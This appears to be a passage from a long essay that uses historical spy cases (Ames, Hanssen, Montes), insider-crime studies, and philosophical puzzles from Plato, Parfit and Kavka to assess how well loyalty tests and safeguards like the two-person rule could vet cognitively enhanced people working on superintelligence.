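In hindsight, Ames's record looks damning. He got drunk at official functions, left a briefcase of classified papers on a subway train, and did not report a relationship with a foreign woman until long after the rules required it. The CIA never officially reprimanded him in 31 years. His supervisors in Mexico City knew about his drinking and poor work but did not object when another division asked for him. His new supervisors, who knew about neither problem, put him in charge of analysing Soviet counterintelligence cases.

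But many loyal officers behaved the same way. Ames recalled a counsellor telling him that his drinking was not serious compared with that of many others in his part of the agency. In a separate inquiry, a CIA investigator reviewed 90 employees of one office, found ten suspects, and complained of "so many problem personalities" that nobody stood out. Suppose 40% of spies and 20% of loyal officers drink heavily. If one officer in 1,000 is a spy, the chance that a heavy drinker is a spy is still only about one in 500. Supervisors could reasonably have moved a drunk and careless officer out of a sensitive post, but they could not have concluded he was a spy.

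Other warnings were much more specific. In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. He reported this and other suspicious incidents to a supervisor, who dismissed them. No rule required the supervisor to pass the information on, and the Bureau had no office responsible for collecting it. In 1996 a colleague of Montes reported a concern about her, but security staff decided there was too little to investigate. In Rome, one of Ames's subordinates searched the office database and concluded that Ames was not reporting all his meetings with a Soviet official, but told no senior manager.

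Several spies could also watch the people who might have caught them. Philby ran the work against Soviet spies. Ames was one of three CIA officers who questioned Vitaly Yurchenko, an important KGB defector, and he told the Soviets everything Yurchenko said. Hanssen searched the FBI's computer system for his own name and address, and in 1999 he found the file on the search for a Russian spy, who was Hanssen himself. Montes asked for her own security file under a privacy law, and the agency gave her all the investigative material in it. If an institution puts its cleverest people in charge of security, as it might well do with enhanced people, any schemer among them gets the best view of what the evaluators know.

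### What exposed them

The table adds one more case, Edward Lee Howard, whom the CIA dismissed in 1983.

| Spy | Years of spying | Early warning | What exposed the spying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philby | 1934 to 1963, with gaps | Communist wife, flight of two fellow spies | A defector's information and an old friend's testimony |
| Koecher | At the CIA from 1973, arrested 1984 | Unclear | An FBI investigation, whose origin is disputed |
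| The CIA's Cuban agents | Varied | Unclear | A defector |
| Howard | 1985 | Admissions in a polygraph test | A defector |
| Ames | 1985 to 1994 | Drinking, security breaches, sudden wealth | A colleague's suspicion, then bank records |
| Hanssen | 1979 to 2001, with gaps | Unexplained cash, security breaches | A KGB file that the FBI bought |
| Montes | 1985 to 2001 | A lie on her application, a colleague's concern | That concern, once the FBI was looking for an unknown Cuban agent |
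| Rocha | 1981 to 2023, according to prosecutors | Unclear | Information given to the FBI, then an undercover officer |

No routine test exposed anyone in the table. An undercover FBI officer did test Rocha by posing as a Cuban intelligence agent and letting him talk about his past work, but he did so because the FBI already suspected Rocha.

Howard did make damaging admissions during a polygraph test in 1983, and the CIA, which had been training him for Moscow, abruptly dismissed him. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that he grew bitter and retaliated by betraying CIA operations to the KGB. The test correctly identified a risk, but the CIA's response led to the betrayal. An institution that rejected an enhanced candidate after showing her its secrets could make the same mistake with someone much more dangerous.

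Ames's case shows most clearly how different kinds of evidence combine. In 1991 a joint CIA and FBI team listed 198 CIA employees who had had access to the cases the KGB had broken up. If exactly one of them was the spy, each started with a chance of one in 198. That is about 0.5%, five times the rate in the National Research Council's example of ten spies among 10,000 employees. Evidence about individuals can then be added, although the second and fourth figures in this calculation are invented:

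1. Each person on the list starts with a 0.5% chance of being the spy.
2. Suppose that the spy is sure to show unexplained wealth and that one loyal employee in 20 does too. Ames's wealth raises his chance to about 9%.
3. At the Council's strict threshold, passing a polygraph test divides the odds of guilt by about 4.2. Ames's pass lowers his chance to about 2.4%, which is still almost five times the average for the list.
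4. The team later found that many of his bank deposits matched his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. If only one loyal person in 10,000 would show such a match, his chance rises to 99.6%.

Ames's polygraph pass, together with a thinly researched report that his wife's family in Colombia was rich, persuaded investigators to put the inquiry on hold in the autumn of 1991. They resumed it in the spring of 1992, and by August they had learned from his banks that hundreds of thousands of dollars had passed through his accounts. Between 1985 and 1993 he spent at least $1.4 million while taking home about $336,000 in pay.

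Someone no cleverer than Ames could have found that his spending was suspicious. In November 1989, a colleague who knew the couple, and knew that the wife's family was not wealthy, reported it. The CIA's only investigator on the case then left for a two-month training course, and no one took over. When he came back, the agency assigned him other leads. The security office did not ask other banks for records in 1990. Its officials later said they had not known the law allowed it.

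Bank records would have revealed much less about Montes, who spied out of conviction. Hanssen did take money, more than $600,000, and kept some of it in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters, but nobody looked. The FBI identified him after buying material from the KGB's file on its anonymous American agent, including a recording of his voice. Defectors or purchased files contributed to four of the eight exposures in the table. The vetting officers' skill mattered little in those cases, because the information came from the other side.

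### The harm done to innocent people

In 1988 the CIA investigated an employee who had access to some of the lost cases, had trouble with polygraph tests and, according to a tip, was spending far more than a CIA salary would allow. The money came from a spouse's inheritance, and the employee had nothing to do with the losses, but the CIA still removed the employee from sensitive operations. Ames, the actual spy, also credited his wealth to his wife's family, but he passed his polygraph tests. In 1990 the CIA moved him, partly because of doubts about him, to a post that gave him access to data on American double agents.

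While searching for the spy later identified as Hanssen, the FBI decided early on that he worked for the CIA and settled on one CIA officer whose behaviour was ambiguous and sometimes suspicious. A long investigation found no conclusive evidence against the officer. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that the investigators nevertheless grew so committed to their theory that they lost some of their objectivity, partly because they believed they had chosen him by a scientific process. They sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that treated him as the spy, although several senior FBI managers doubted that he was. The FBI identified Hanssen while prosecutors were considering the report, and later exonerated the CIA officer.

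Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, defected to the United States in 1964 and said the KGB had not recruited Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin. An earlier defector, Anatoliy Golitsyn, had warned that the KGB would later send false defectors. Some CIA officers concluded that Nosenko was one, and contradictions in his story seemed to confirm it. The agency held him for more than three years without trial, much of the time in solitary confinement. After a further review, it accepted him as genuine, released him, paid him compensation and hired him as a consultant, though some officers never changed their minds.

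James Angleton, who headed the CIA's counterintelligence staff until 1974, had been friends with Philby and trusted Golitsyn. His search for a Soviet agent inside the CIA put dozens of officers under suspicion and found no spy. Several lost promotions or their careers, and Congress later allowed the agency to compensate some of them.

Angleton's fear had some basis, since the KGB did deceive the CIA on a large scale. To protect Ames, it spread the story that Howard was to blame for the lost agents, told the CIA through various sources that careless officers had caused the losses, and used one arrested agent to contact someone in America as if he were still free. But if an evaluator believes that the other side can fake anything, no good result can count as evidence. By this reasoning, if Nosenko's information was false, he was a plant, and if it was true, the KGB must have supplied it to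 make him credible. Each favourable fact has a likelihood ratio of 1, while each unfavourable one still counts against him, so he can only look guiltier over time.

Evaluators of enhanced people could easily make this mistake, because they would have good reason to think the person could fake a lot. They could partly avoid it by writing down, before each check, which result would make them trust her more. If no result would, the check can't help her, and they should spend the effort on limiting what she can do.

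Excessive suspicion may also have helped real spies later. In 1986 a presidential advisory board criticised the CIA's Soviet division for being fundamentally unable to imagine that one of its own officers could be a spy. Ames had by then been spying for about a year. Memories of Angleton's search may have contributed to this failure, although the board's findings don't establish that.

### Applying the cases to enhanced people

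None of these spies seems to have been far more intelligent than the people vetting them, so vetting can fail without a large gap in ability. Ames dropped out of the University of Chicago with failing grades, later earned a B-minus average elsewhere, and ended his career ranked in the bottom sixth of officers at his grade. Hanssen was good with computers but an average student and a mediocre agent. The Justice Department's Inspector General concluded that he escaped detection because of the FBI's poor security, not because he was a "master spy".

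Much of the vetting in these cases was careless, so they don't show that vetting must fail when evaluators are much less intelligent than the people they vet. The CIA would probably have caught Ames years earlier if it had compared his bank records with his salary, given his polygraph examiners the background file and followed up his colleagues' reports. Hanssen said after his arrest that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great, and he named financial disclosure as the measure most likely to have deterred him. Ames likewise said he might not have started if he had known a polygraph test was due the next year, though convicted spies have a reason to blame lax security.

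The FBI promised reforms after the Hanssen case, but the Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that its supervisors later failed to act promptly on employees' concerns about Leandro Aragoncillo, an analyst who sent classified documents to opposition politicians in the Philippines. The Bureau investigated him aggressively only after another agency alerted it.

The cases also include only the spies who were caught, and they were probably less able than the rest. Suppose half of all spies are ordinary, with a 10% chance of exposure each year, and half are exceptionally able, with a 2% chance. Over a 25-year career, the authorities would catch 93% of the ordinary spies and 40% of the able ones, so 70% of the spies in the case histories would be ordinary. A defence counterintelligence official told the Defense Department Office of the Inspector General, "We only really catch the dumb spies". He thought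 they had caught Montes, whose supervisors gave her the highest ratings, only by luck.

The Cuban case is less biased toward careless spies, because a defector who knows all the agents exposes the careful ones too. It is also the most discouraging case, because almost all the CIA's agents in Cuba were disloyal and the agency's vetting had missed nearly all of them. But those agents had the support of a skilled intelligence service, and the CIA had little access to Cuba. The case is therefore better evidence about a weak evaluator facing a coordinated group than about one clever person deceiving an evaluator.

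A clean record is limited evidence of loyalty, because spies can go undetected for years. Ames, Montes and Hanssen spied for about 15 years on average, counting from first contact to arrest and including Hanssen's pauses. If a spy has a one-in-15 chance of exposure each year, about half of spies will still be undiscovered after ten years. Ten clean years are therefore about twice as likely for a loyal person as for a spy, which would raise confidence in someone's loyalty from 90% to about 95%. The true ratio is probably lower, because the average leaves out every spy who was never caught.

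Many of the exposures also depended on the spy working for a foreign service, which keeps files, pays money, arranges meetings and employs officers who may defect. An enhanced person who meant to betray an institution for her own purposes would have no handler, no payments and no file that someone could buy. Montes came closest, because she wanted no money, chose what to hand over and carried no documents out of the building, but she still had to meet Cuban officers every two or three weeks for years. Someone working alone could avoid such meetings and would leave less evidence until she acted. If she needed accomplices, she would share some of a spy's risks, because any of them could report her.

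## Why a sincere person may not stay loyal

A better test would probably have cleared Ana Montes in 1980, because she began working for Cuba only years later. To see what better tests would leave unknown about an enhanced person, suppose someone invented a lie detector that caught every false statement, no matter how clever or well prepared the speaker was.

Evaluators could learn a great deal from a machine that detected whether a candidate believed her own answers. They could ask whether she works for anyone else, is hiding a plan, or has ever broken an important promise when she thought nobody would find out. But her answers could cover only her past and her present state of mind. If they asked whether she would still be loyal in twenty years, the machine could confirm only that her forecast was sincere. She might still change after learning something new, coming under pressure or undergoing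 another enhancement.

### Loyal when first cleared

PERSEREC, a research centre in the US Defense Department, collects public information on Americans who spied against their country. In *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, Herbig and Wiskoff (2002) analysed 150 of these cases and concluded that very few people apply for a security clearance intending to spy. They wrote that "people change", and that most spies decide later because of opportunity, need and their circumstances at the time.

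Some spies are already disloyal when they are hired. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947* (Herbig, 2017), which covers 209 cases, describes three who worked for Cuba. Cuban intelligence recruited Montes and a fellow student before either began the government work that made them valuable, and it told the third, a lecturer, to look for a job with access to secrets. A perfect lie detector at the job interview would have caught all three. Such spies may be more common than the records suggest, because foreign services train their recruits to avoid detection and convicted spies have a motive to say they started out loyal.

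Herbig and Wiskoff found that the most serious losses came from people who had held positions of trust for years, while the vetting system spent most of its money on newcomers. According to a document in the CIA's online reading room, the emphasis on checks before employment is misplaced because agencies hardly ever deny a clearance because of them. This argument is weaker than it looks, since the prospect of a check may keep some people from applying.

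A background check also needs some reason to think that a person's past behaviour predicts her future behaviour. When the National Research Council reviewed polygraph screening of job applicants, it found no explicit statement of a plausible theory linking past behaviour, such as illegal drug use, to future behaviour of a different kind, such as revealing secrets. An investigator who interviews neighbours needs such a theory too. Some 80% of the spies Herbig and Wiskoff studied had shown at least one behaviour or circumstance that federal guidelines treat as a warning, but this can't supply the theory, because nobody could say how many loyal employees had done the same.

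### How people lose their convictions

Plato saw the possibility that sincere people will lose their loyalty as a central problem in choosing rulers. In Book III of the *Republic*, Socrates wants to choose them from the guardians, the city's soldiers, and looks for those who will believe all their lives that they must do what is best for the city. He says people lose true beliefs against their will in three ways. Time or a persuasive argument steals the belief, pain or grief forces it out, and pleasure or fear bewitches the person into dropping it. He would therefore test the guardians from childhood with tasks that make the belief easy to forget, with hardship, and with frights followed by pleasures, as a trainer leads colts into noise to find the timid ones. Only those who pass as children, as young people and as adults may rule. As a further safeguard, he forbids the guardians to own land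 or gold.

Modern evidence is mostly about pain and grief. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 41 of their 150 spies (27%) had gone through a personal crisis, such as a divorce, a death or a new love affair, shortly before they began spying. They admit that this proves little, because most people have some upheaval in any eight months. NOIR4USA, which presents the psychiatrist David Charney's work with insider spies, describes a more specific trigger, in which a person comes to see themselves as a failure, finds the feeling intolerable, and gets relief by deciding to spy. An enhanced person might seldom fail by ordinary standards, but people judge themselves by what they and others expected, and someone the world had asked to make superintelligence safe could easily feel that she was failing.

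An enhanced person would probably differ most from the spies in how arguments could change her loyalties. She would meet many more arguments against her employers than other people do, including her own, and few colleagues could help her find the flaws. Plato says that people lose true beliefs against their will but give up false ones willingly once they learn better. So if an enhanced researcher stops believing in her institution, someone has to work out whether a clever argument has misled her or she has noticed something that everyone else missed.

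Further enhancement could change a sincere person's loyalties, a danger Plato had no reason to consider. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* uses depression to illustrate how little a sincere wish can do against a change in the brain. A person with depression may sincerely want to enjoy what she used to enjoy, yet be unable to. The post relies on introspection to keep values steady, but concedes that most people are bad at this, for example when they have just become powerful.

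### Small yearly risks

Suppose a person has a 1% chance each year of turning against those she serves. The chance that she stays loyal for 20 years is 0.99^20, or 82%. If 50 people each have this risk and turn independently of one another, the chance that all of them stay loyal for 20 years is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. If the yearly risk is 0.1% instead, that chance is 37%.

| Yearly chance of turning | One person stays loyal for 20 years | All 50 stay loyal for 20 years |
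|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 90% |

These rates are illustrations, and spy records suggest that the real rate among ordinary clearance holders is far lower. By Herbig's count, about 50 of the 74 known spies who began spying in the 1980s held a clearance at the time, or about five a year. The Defense Department alone had 4.3 million clearance holders in 1985, so there was roughly one known case a year for every 900,000 clearance holders. Even if a hundred spies went undetected for each known one, the rate would be close to the bottom row of the table.

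That rate probably does not apply to enhanced people. Most clearance holders had little that a foreign power would pay for, and almost half of the spies in the 2002 study were paid nothing. Few of them could have changed the course of history by switching sides. People working on a technology that might give its owner control of the world would face much greater temptation, and their yearly rate could be hundreds of times higher even if they were chosen well.

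The calculation also assumes that everybody runs the same risk. The CIA's *Psychology of Espionage* gives reasons to doubt this. It describes personality, crisis and opportunity as reinforcing one another, so that someone with a troublesome mix of traits tends to have more crises than others. If one person in ten had a 10% yearly risk and the other nine had none, the average in the first year would still be 1%, but the chance that all 50 stay loyal for 20 years would rise from 0.004% to about 1%. Those odds are still poor, but if the risk is this concentrated, an institution that could identify the vulnerable few would remove nearly all of it.

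Enhanced people might also become disloyal together, since they would talk to each other constantly and might all find the same argument convincing. In the extreme case, there is a 1% chance each year that all 50 become disloyal, and otherwise none do. The group then has an 82% chance of staying loyal for 20 years, and an 18% chance of becoming 50 brilliant opponents at once. No division of duties within the group would protect the institution against that.

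### Loyal to whom

A person can be loyal to her evaluators, to an institution or to a principle, and these loyalties can conflict. Suppose an enhanced researcher discovers that the directors of her laboratory plan to use its AI to take over the government. If she is loyal to the directors, she helps them. If she is loyal to the institution, she goes to its board or to a court. If she is loyal to the principle that nobody should hold such power, she might publish the plan or destroy the work. Even if she sincerely promised her evaluators that she would serve the laboratory, her honesty could later lead her to break with them.

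Governments already deal with a milder version of this conflict. Herbig counts leaking to the press as one of five types of espionage, and "divided loyalties", which include ties to another country and ideological commitments, are the second most common motive among spies who began after 1990. A CIA essay explains that a 2003 article left out leaking because it was not a leading threat then, but says it has since become one. Some leakers act on principle and others out of vanity or resentment, but the agency loses the secrets in either case.

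An evaluator with a perfect lie detector should therefore ask the candidate both whether she is loyal and what would make her stop being loyal. If she truthfully answers "I would never break with you," she would also follow bad directors. The best answer an institution could hope for is probably a short, definite list of conditions, because the institution can examine the list and decide whether to accept it. But the candidate will one day judge whether those conditions hold, and the institution may not be able to follow her reasoning.

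Broad principles carry a further risk. A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* argues that a kind person with no specific commitment to the people now alive could, after further thought, come to accept some form of utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about the greatest total well-being. The commenter says that under nearly every form of it, it would be right to put the matter and energy that existing people depend on to better use. A reply doubts that a truly kind person would ever reason her way to killing anybody. Both might be right about different people, so evaluators have a reason to want a promise to particular people as well as kindness.

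### The Russian who expects to change

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), quoted in Beck's *Parfit and the Russians* (1989), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates in several years. As a socialist, he intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to revoke it, and she refuses.

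The young man would pass any lie detector test when he says he means to give up the land. Unlike most people, he also doubts his own prediction that he will do it, and he acts on that doubt.

Parfit thinks the wife is right. In his view, a chain of psychological connections, such as memories, makes someone the same person over time, and these connections come in degrees. When they grow weak enough, we can speak of an earlier and a later self. Only the self to whom she made the promise could release her from it, and that self is gone. By the same reasoning, a promise made long ago may bind the person who made it less than it once did.

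Beck objects that Parfit applies his theory only in part. If nobody can bind another self by a promise, the young Russian had no right to sign away land that his later self would inherit. His wife has lived through the same twenty years, so she may also be a new self, no longer bound by her promise. Their marriage also rests on an old promise, and if his change of self resembles death, she is arguably his widow and can't revoke anything. Beck concludes that in Parfit's world nobody could sincerely make a long-term promise. He also points out that a man who stops being a socialist keeps many of his memories, character traits and projects.

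Raising someone's IQ by 50 points might change her more than twenty years of ordinary life would, and on Parfit's view an oath she took beforehand would bind her only weakly afterwards. Whether or not he is right, evaluators need to know whether she will consider herself bound. Most people who remember making a promise do, but a very clever person who wanted to escape an oath would find a respectable argument for doing so in Parfit.

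### Intending what one will have no reason to do

Another puzzle is about whether a clear-sighted person can form the intention that an evaluator wants. The philosopher Gregory Kavka published it in 1983, and Somers (2010) retells it in *Kavka's toxin puzzle*. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it, and you would be paid hours before the time to do so.

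The offer is harder to accept than it looks. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking can only make you ill, so you will have no reason to drink. You can foresee this tonight, and if you know that you won't drink, you can't sincerely intend to, so you don't get the money.

An institution with a perfect lie detector would be making a similar offer if it gave an enhanced candidate a powerful post on the condition that she now sincerely intended to stay loyal, even after the post had given her everything she wanted from it. A clear-sighted candidate who cared only about herself would foresee that loyalty would then bring her nothing, so she couldn't sincerely intend it and would fail the test. A selfish candidate of ordinary ability might not think that far ahead, and so might sincerely intend to be loyal and pass. In this case, high intelligence would make a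 person easier to judge. An enhanced candidate who passed would probably have a reason for loyalty that outlasts its rewards, such as caring about the people she serves or about keeping her word.

A candidate might also have fooled herself. The rules of Kavka's toxin puzzle forbid tricks such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, but nobody could enforce that ban on someone who wanted the post badly enough to alter her own mind. With better tools for changing the brain, she might make herself loyal only for the week of the test.

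The argument also depends on an almost perfect detector. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, turns the puzzle into a calculation of expected winnings and finds that the course of action it recommends is irrational. He takes this failure as a clue to what intentions are. He also notes that current estimates put the accuracy of real lie detection at 70 to 80%, for both liars and truthful people, though he says it is difficult to determine. At 75% accuracy, someone who falsely says she intends to drink the toxin would be paid one time in four, so a schemer who understood the puzzle would simply lie.

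### Promises kept at a cost

The commenter who worried about kindness wants to see a record of promises kept at a sacrifice. Such a record is strongest when the person expected no reward, because keeping a promise publicly also earns a good reputation. Evaluators rarely hear about promises that nobody else knew of, but with a perfect lie detector they could ask the person about them.

One person's record of kept promises is limited evidence because one life contains few serious tests. Someone with a 14% chance each year of breaking an important promise would still have about a 5% chance of going twenty years without breaking one. By the usual statistical standard, twenty clean years therefore rule out only yearly risks above 14%, but a group of 50 needs each member's yearly risk to be far below 1%. Ruling out risks above 0.1% takes about 3,000 years of clean conduct, which 150 similar people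 could supply in 20 years and the first 50 enhanced people in 60.

This calculation gives every year equal weight, so it undervalues the record of a person who has kept her word under great temptation. Someone who returned a fortune that nobody would have missed has given better evidence of her honesty than someone who has never had the chance to steal. Even so, no promise she has kept can show for certain how she would respond to a temptation she has never faced.

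The same commenter suggests studying how couples stay committed to each other, since both partners may change a great deal over a long marriage. The commenter also points out that the comparison is flawed because couples grow together, while an enhanced person would grow without the people she had promised to serve. She would have to keep caring about them when they could no longer really work with her.

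### Arrangements that bind

The Russian gave the decision to his wife instead of relying on his own character. She doesn't have to be cleverer than he is or win an argument with him. She only has to keep saying no, so a person of ordinary intelligence could hold such a veto over an enhanced one. The drawback is that she must also refuse when he is right. If the peasants had come to prefer money to land, a wife who kept her promise to the letter would have ignored their preference.

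Outside incentives give people a reason to follow through, which is largely why Kavka's rules forbid them and institutions like them. If you signed a contract to forfeit two million dollars unless you drank the toxin, you would have a reason to drink it, and could easily intend to. An enhanced researcher could likewise put her savings, freedom to travel or laboratory access at stake. But it is hard to find a stake that would still matter to somebody about to gain control of a superintelligence. The commenter speculates about making the mind believe in reward and punishment after everything is over, as some religious people do, but admits that it would basically have to believe a falsehood. An enhanced person seems less likely than anyone else to keep believing it.

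Offering to accept a lifelong veto is also evidence of loyalty, because a candidate who expects to stay loyal gives up little by accepting it, while one who plans a betrayal gives up everything she hoped to gain. But a loyal candidate might also refuse because she fears what the institution could become and wants to remain free to break with it. An evaluator who treated every refusal as a sign of planned betrayal would lose some of the most principled people. One solution might be to give the veto to somebody neither side controls, such as a court.

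### Asking again

Herbig and Wiskoff concluded that agencies should move resources from vetting newcomers to watching people who already have access. At the time, the Defense Department reviewed its holders of high-level clearances about every five years. Researchers at PERSEREC were developing a system that would continually check computer records of crime, credit and foreign travel, and trigger a full review whenever something looked wrong. Earlier research also supported reviewing people at random times rather than predictable ones.

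At least six of the 150 spies got or kept a clearance while already spying, because the reviewers were judging general reliability and not searching for spies. A perfect lie detector would have caught all six if the examiner had asked the right question.

The frequency of testing matters a great deal. Suppose the institution tests everyone in the group of 50 with a 1% yearly risk, and removes anyone who has turned. If it tests once a year, someone who turns has six months on average before her next test, and the chance that the group contains at least one such person at any given moment is about 22%. With weekly tests, that chance is about 0.5%. Frequent testing protects an institution against betrayals that take months to prepare, like most spying, but does little about a person who changes her mind when the opportunity arrives and can act within the hour.

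Frequent checks can also cause the betrayals they are meant to prevent. In 1984 an engineer with heavy debts feared he would lose his clearance and job at his coming review, so he tried to pay the debts by selling secrets to the Soviet Union. If people lose their careers for admitting a doubt, they have a reason to act on it before the next test instead. American agencies have offered confidential help to employees in difficulty, but Herbig and Wiskoff report that employees did not trust the promise of confidentiality.

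An honest answer also does not help if nobody acts on it. An Air Force sergeant stationed in Berlin in the early 1980s told his supervisors that he was unhappy and asked them to take away his clearance. Because he would have been hard to replace, they recommended counselling and left him in his post. He gave secrets to East Germany for the next six years. An enhanced researcher would be much harder to replace, so supervisors might be even more reluctant to remove one.

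## How well safeguards hold against a capable insider

A safeguard such as a locked door works the same way whether a person lied at her interview, changed her mind last week or is loyal but mistaken. This makes safeguards attractive to an institution that employs enhanced people, since it might never notice a change of heart in someone able to hide it.

Suppose a laboratory keeps a dangerous virus in a freezer. It could use six kinds of safeguard:

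- Under a two-person rule, the freezer opens only when two people use separate keys, so a thief needs help.
- Under separation of duties, the person who takes out samples does not keep the count of what is left, so a theft leaves a mismatch that the thief can't correct.
- Compartmented access lets each researcher into only the rooms she needs, so one traitor can steal one strain instead of the whole collection.
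- An independent auditor, who answers to nobody in the laboratory, counts the vials on dates the staff can't predict.
- Limited terms make the keyholder hand over after a few years to a successor, who may notice what is odd about the records.
- Reversible decisions leave time to undo a mistake. An order to ship a sample might take effect only after a week, for example.

Limited terms give a disloyal keyholder less time to plan and cover her tracks, but they don't make it less likely that somebody becomes disloyal. At the 1% yearly risk used earlier, that chance is 18% over 20 years, whether one keyholder serves the whole period or four successive keyholders serve five years each.

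Greater intelligence helps a thief more against some of these safeguards than others. It doesn't change an accurate count of the vials, but it could help a good deal in persuading a second keyholder, who has to judge the thief's reason for opening the freezer.

### Barings, the anthrax letters and the NSA

The London merchant bank Barings collapsed in February 1995 because of one trader, Nick Leeson, who ran its futures business in Singapore. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) summarises the official British inquiry. Barings had authorised Leeson to trade the same contracts on the Singapore and Osaka exchanges and profit from small differences in price, which carries little risk. He also bet secretly on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices. Banks normally have one team to make trades (the front office) and another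 to record and settle them (the back office). Leeson controlled both, so he could hide his losses in secret accounts and alter the details of his trades. The hidden losses passed £200 million by the end of 1994 and reached £827 million two months later, more than twice the group's recorded capital of about £350 million.

Several people could have stopped Leeson. The chancellor, Kenneth Clarke, told Parliament that Barings' internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that Leeson give up the back office, and that the bank had not acted on this (Hansard, 1995). Barings in London sent him money without independently checking his requests. Managers thought they were lending more than £300 million to clients who had put up only about £31 million as security, and did not ask why. An outside auditor judged the controls in Singapore satisfactory. The Independent reported that Leeson lied to external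 auditors and dodged meetings with executives who wanted explanations. The newspaper also reported that Singapore's inquiry concluded Barings could probably have saved itself by acting at any time before February 1995.

Barings let Leeson both trade and run the back office, so he had no separation of duties to defeat. The British inquiry blamed people who had failed to do their jobs, and did not accept that the business was too complex to control. The case is good evidence that one person with both jobs can ruin a bank, but weak evidence about how a separate back office would have fared against a much cleverer trader.

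Letters containing anthrax spores, posted to American journalists and politicians in autumn 2001, killed five people and made 17 others ill. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, had acted alone. The Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010) quotes the official finding that the spores came from a single batch that Ivins had created and maintained. Investigators did not establish this until 2007, partly because scientists first had to develop the method for tracing the spores. Ivins died by suicide before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case against him.

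If the Justice Department is right that Ivins mailed the anthrax letters, a test of loyalty to the United States might well have cleared him. Bunn and Sagan (2014) report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that he had no sympathy with al-Qaeda, although the letters were written to look as if he did. He seems to have mainly wanted to revive national interest in the threat of anthrax, which would also have helped his vaccine work. An enhanced researcher could likewise persuade herself that a small disaster would teach the world a useful lesson. A second keyholder or an outside count of the spores would have hindered Ivins whatever his motives were.

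Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million documents from the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2012 and 2013, by the Pentagon's count. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) describes the 40 measures against insiders that the agency then drew up. In June 2015 the agency told Congress that it had completed 34 of them. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven that auditors thought especially important. It found that the agency had carried out two effectively and two partly, and had failed on three.

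One half-finished measure was a two-person rule for server rooms. Auditors found unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment at three of the four sites they visited. The agency had also promised to cut the number of people with special access to its systems, but it did not know how many there had been before the breach. It withdrew access from many users and made them reapply, and the number then rose steadily. For staff allowed to copy data onto removable devices, it claimed a reduction by comparing the number of new applications with an old estimate it could not support.

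The NSA replied that it had to balance security against a mission that changed daily, and that its layers of defence had significantly reduced the risk. The Department of Defense Inspector General agreed that some risks had fallen. But two years later the NSA's own inspector general found that the agency had still not carried out plans for multi-person access to data centres, according to a press report reposted on the Interesting People mailing list.

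This matters for the optimists' plan because *Why would making humans smarter help?* makes the safety of enhanced researchers depend partly on a well-designed institution. The NSA had money, technical skill, pressure from Congress and a recent catastrophe, yet some of its cabinets were still open three years later. A laboratory full of enhanced people would need to do much better, and would probably have to do so before its first catastrophe.

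### Counting insider crimes

Bunn and Sagan compare insider cases from nuclear sites, banks, armies and other guarded organisations. Insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In a database they cite of crimes at guarded non-nuclear sites, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts, and conspiracies of several insiders made up about 10% of the crimes. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

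The best figures on warning signs come from a study of computer sabotage in essential industries, which Bunn and Sagan also cite. Supervisors or colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour in 97% of the saboteurs beforehand, and the organisations ignored it. In 92% of cases the attack followed a bad experience at work, such as a dismissal or demotion. The saboteurs mostly used their knowledge of the security system to create ways in that the organisation did not know about.

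These studies start from crimes that happened, so they can't show how many others the same safeguards prevented. They are more useful for showing how installed safeguards fail. Researchers defeated all 120 types of tamper-proof seal they tested, in about five minutes on average, and the standard inspection did not detect the tampering. A Russian nuclear institute had two radiation detectors outside its vault, and it switched off the more sensitive one every Thursday because work in the next building kept setting it off. Employees would have known the schedule and could have timed a theft for a Thursday.

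An enhanced insider would probably find more of these gaps, and sooner. Bunn and Sagan recommend having inventive people look for ways past the system and rewarding them for what they find. An institution with enhanced staff could give this job to the rival team of fault-finders described earlier, who would attack the safeguards on paper.

### The two-person rule in numbers

Suppose 1% of staff are disloyal, independently of one another, and the institution pairs people at random. The probability that both members of a pair are disloyal is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. On these assumptions, the two-person rule makes a betrayal a hundred times less likely than if the institution trusted one person alone.

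However, a schemer may persuade or mislead a loyal partner. Suppose this works 20% of the time. The chance that exactly one member of the pair is disloyal is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 1.98%. A fifth of that is 0.396%, and adding the 0.01% chance that both are disloyal gives 0.406%, or about one in 250. Nearly all the risk now comes from pairs with one loyal member. The last column of the table covers an institution with a hundred staff in 50 fixed pairs, any of which could cause the disaster.

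| Chance of winning over or misleading a loyal partner | How often the rule fails for a random pair | Chance that at least one of 50 pairs fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 1 in 250 | 18% |
| 34% | 1 in 146 | 29% |
| 48% | 1 in 104 | 38% |
| 100% | 1 in 50 | 63% |

In the bottom row, as in the earlier example of a hundred staff, one traitor is enough.

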